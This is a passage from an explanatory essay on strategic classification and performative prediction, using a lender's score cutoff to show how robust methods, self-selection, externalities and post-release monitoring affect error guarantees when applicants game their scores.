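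*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also bounds how far the chosen rule is from the best one, but the bound requires the risk to curve upward around its minimum. The score example lacks this curvature. When half of applicants respond, every cutoff from 5 to 7 has the same error, so a lender that slightly misjudges that share may choose 7 instead of 5. This barely affects accuracy, but many qualified applicants would have to raise their scores to be approved.

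### Preparing for a range of responses

The other approach Kehrenberg and colleagues describe for handling a wrong model is to prepare for the worst response in a set. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) start with the rule-maker's best guess at the distribution map, add every map within a chosen distance of it, and look for the rule with the lowest worst-case risk over that set. If the true map is in the set, the true risk can't exceed that worst case.

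The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the true distribution assigns positive probability to anything the guess rules out. If the cutoff is 7 and the lender guesses that everyone can add up to exactly 2 points, it expects nobody to present a score between 5 and 7. If applicants can really add only 1.9, those who start between 5 and 5.1 can't reach the cutoff and stay where they are. The true map then lies outside the set, however large the lender makes it, so the guess has to include some noise.

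The type of loss matters as well. When the loss counts errors, the worst-case risk increases with the error under the original guess, so the method picks the same rule as before. Xue and Sun tested the method with a loss that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, using credit records with simulated responses and an assumed response strength of 0.5. When the true strength could lie in a wide range around that value, the robust rule had a better worst case than the ordinary one, though either rule could be better for any single true strength.

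Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, build the set from possible costs instead. They study a rule-maker that must commit to one rule without trying others first, and they prove that even a small error in the assumed cost can make a rule very inaccurate on some population. Suppose half of the lender's applicants start at 4.95 and half at 5.05. If they are willing to add up to 2 points, a cutoff of 7 classifies everyone correctly. If they are willing to add 2.1, everyone gets in, and if only 1.9, nobody does. Either way, half of the decisions are wrong.

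That population is artificial, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld find that small errors can also be very harmful when each class follows a bell curve, especially with many features. Errors about features that cost little to change are the most harmful. If a person will spend 2 units, overestimating a cost of 1 per point by 0.1 changes the predicted move from 2 points to about 1.8, while overestimating a cost of 0.1 by the same amount changes it from 20 points to 10.

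Assuming the largest plausible response isn't safe either. A lender that publishes a cutoff of 8 because applicants might add 3 points to their scores will reject the qualified people who start between 5 and 6 if they add only 2.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld look for the linear rule with the lowest worst-case loss over a whole set of cost functions. For any given rule, a cost function affects the loss only by limiting how much a person can raise their score. Their algorithm finds the worst such limit in the set, adjusts the rule to do better against it, and repeats. With enough repetitions and records, the rule's worst-case loss gets close to the lowest that any linear rule can achieve. The loss they use is never smaller than the error rate. The resulting bound holds even if costs change after deployment, as long as they stay in the set.

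In the score example, if *r* lies between *a* and *b*, the best cutoff by this standard is 5 + (*a* + *b*)/2, with a worst-case error of (*b* − *a*)/20. Widening that range by one point therefore adds 5 percentage points to the worst-case error.

### One complete guarantee

Suppose the lender is confident that *r* is between 1 and 3 but doesn't know how original scores are distributed. It has 2,000 old records and wants to know the worst error it could get with a cutoff of 7. It only has to test the two extremes. If *r* is 1, the cutoff wrongly rejects everyone who starts between 5 and 6, and if *r* is 3, it wrongly accepts everyone who starts between 4 and 5. Any value in between causes only some of these errors.

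If each range contains 10% of the records, the estimated worst-case error is 10%. To be 95% confident about both estimates, the lender adds a sampling margin of 3.0 percentage points, again from Hoeffding's inequality. It can then state that a cutoff of 7 will misjudge at most 13% of future applicants, provided that:

1. The records are a random sample, with original scores, of the population that future applicants will come from.
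2. Everyone who scores 5 or more will repay, nobody else will, and raising a score doesn't change this.
3. Everyone will add up to the same *r*, which is between 1 and 3, and will do so only if it gets them accepted.
4. One person's response doesn't affect another's.

The third condition is stronger than it may seem. Suppose *r* varies, so that people with starting scores between 4 and 5 can add 3 points while those between 5 and 6 can add only 1. The lender then makes both kinds of error at once and misjudges 20% of applicants. If *r* is unrelated to starting score, the 10% figure still holds on average, before the sampling margin.

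An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. If 90% of applicants add 2 points and the other 10% add only 1, the error rate at a cutoff of 7 is 1% overall but 10% in the smaller group. Xue and Sun give a similar example of a response model that fits a population overall but not its minority.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The range from 1 to 3 corresponds to a cost per point from 2 units down to two-thirds of a unit. If the cost falls to half a unit, as it might if language models did work that applicants used to do themselves, applicants will add up to 4 points and the error will be 20%. Doubling the loan's value to applicants has the same effect.

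Applicants may also change their scores in ways the lender didn't consider. If a broker can raise any score to 7 for 1.5 units, every applicant who starts below 7 can get in at a worthwhile price, and half of all decisions will be wrong. Lin and Zrnic analyze a milder case, where the model omits one feature that people can change. The model's remaining error then depends on how strongly people change that feature and how much weight a rule can give it.

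The rule may also affect who applies. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies job candidates who must pass an automated screen and then a costly trial. For each group of candidates, the firm publishes what share of those who passed the screen turned out to be qualified. If the trial costs a candidate 60% of the job's value, she applies only when her group's share is at least 60%.

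A rule's accuracy on the people who apply can then be higher than, lower than or the same as its accuracy on all candidates. Horowitz and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, a firm can decide which groups apply by adjusting how strictly it screens each one. In the score example, suppose *r* is 3 and people who know they can't reach 7 don't apply. The cutoff still accepts the unqualified tenth of the population with scores between 4 and 5, but they now make up a sixth of applicants, so the error among applicants is 17% even though the lender's records and its range for *r* were both correct.

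One person's gaming can also reduce what others gain from it. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) returns to the parents who buy books for an attic. If every family does this, books become more expensive. If many students claim to be at the top of their class, the university may start to check. Hossain and colleagues subtract these effects from each person's gain and look for a Nash equilibrium among the people who face the rule.

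They prove that a rule-maker can learn a good rule for this equilibrium if it knows how people affect one another, if any two people affect each other equally, and if the effects grow smoothly and at an increasing rate. The cost of a change must also grow with the square of its size. The lender's guarantee has no such terms. If applicants copy one another, its sampling margin is also too small for checks on new cases, because 2,000 people who follow the same adviser provide much less information than 2,000 who decide separately.

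Narrowing the range of possible changes can make a guarantee possible. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study decisions that change the label itself, as when a bad diagnosis causes stress that makes a patient worse. If the chance of each label changes linearly and the rule-maker knows the formula, old records are enough to estimate a rule's error after deployment, but no amount of old data is enough if the change could be anything.

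Proposals for AI systems with formal guarantees face the same limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. If people can change what the system observes, the world model must include how they react to the system. Suppose a verifier proves that a loan-approval system will keep bad loans below 10% of applications when applicants raise their scores by at most 3 points. If real applicants raise theirs by 4, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to them. A world model can allow for a range of reactions, but someone still has to justify that range.

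### Checking the response after release

The lender can test its assumptions by introducing the cutoff of 7 at a few randomly chosen branches and comparing them with the rest. The test works only if applicants know which cutoff they face and can't switch to a more lenient branch. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the lender needs to study only people close enough to cross a cutoff it is considering. In their bound, if half the population is that close, a quarter as many observations are enough.

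A small trial may underestimate the eventual response, because a broker has little reason to develop a trick that works at only three branches, and applicants may take years to learn what works. So the lender should extend the cutoff in stages and keep measuring. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that trials are sometimes impossible or unethical, and that in some fields even one bad round does too much harm. The rule-maker then has to rely more on the range it assumed.

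Presented scores are the first evidence to arrive, and loan repayments come later. With a cutoff of 7, the lender would see the following:

| What applicants do | Scores at exactly 7 | Defaults among accepted | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All add up to 1 point | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Half add up to 2, half never respond | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| All add up to 2 points | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| All add up to 3 points | 30% | 17% | 10% |
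| All add up to 4 points | 40% | 29% | 20% |

The first two rows look the same in the table but call for different decisions. If everyone raises their score by up to 1 point, lowering the cutoff to 6 removes all errors. If only half do, no cutoff has an error below 10%. The lender can tell which case it faces by looking at the scores just below 7. Nobody presents a score between 6 and 7 if everyone responds, but half of the people who started there remain if only half respond.

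A bunching test can miss gaming if people aim imprecisely, because their scores spread out around the cutoff. The lender can then compare the whole distribution with scores from before the rule, or with a survey whose answers don't affect anyone's loan. If 30% of applicants score exactly 7 but none of them default, the added points probably reflect real improvement rather than gaming.

Defaults reveal only mistaken approvals. In the first two rows of the table, every accepted applicant repays, so the rule looks perfect, but the lender is rejecting a tenth of applicants who would also have repaid. The lender normally doesn't find out, because people who don't get a loan have no repayment record.

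Lending to a random sample of everyone below the cutoff would reveal these errors, but it would be expensive. If all applicants raise their scores by up to 1 point, five in six of those loans would default. Lending to a few randomly chosen applicants who present scores between 5 and 7 would be cheaper and would test the cases in doubt. If the lender announces that one in 20 of these applicants will get a loan anyway, the gain from raising a score to 7 falls from 2 units to 1.9, so the test slightly changes how people respond.

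The lender should decide before release what results would make it withdraw the cutoff, since afterward it may be tempted to explain bad ones away. For example, it could withdraw the cutoff if clearly more than 30% of applicants present exactly 7, which would suggest an *r* above the assumed range. Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one can be as high as 46% if the checks are independent. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5%, the lender needs a margin of 3.7 points on each check of 2,000 applicants, so it would act at about 34%.

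A second condition could be a default rate clearly above 17% among accepted applicants. But the lender won't know this rate until the loans fall due, so it should limit how many it makes before then. If applicants turn out to add 4 points, a limit of 500 loans would keep defaults to about 143.

Withdrawing the cutoff also requires a replacement. If applicants have learned to add 4 points, going back to a cutoff of 5 would double the error from 20% to 40%. Raising the cutoff to 9 would remove the errors, but the qualified applicants who start lowest would have to add almost 4 points. It might be better to stop relying on the score for a while and review applications using facts that are harder to change.
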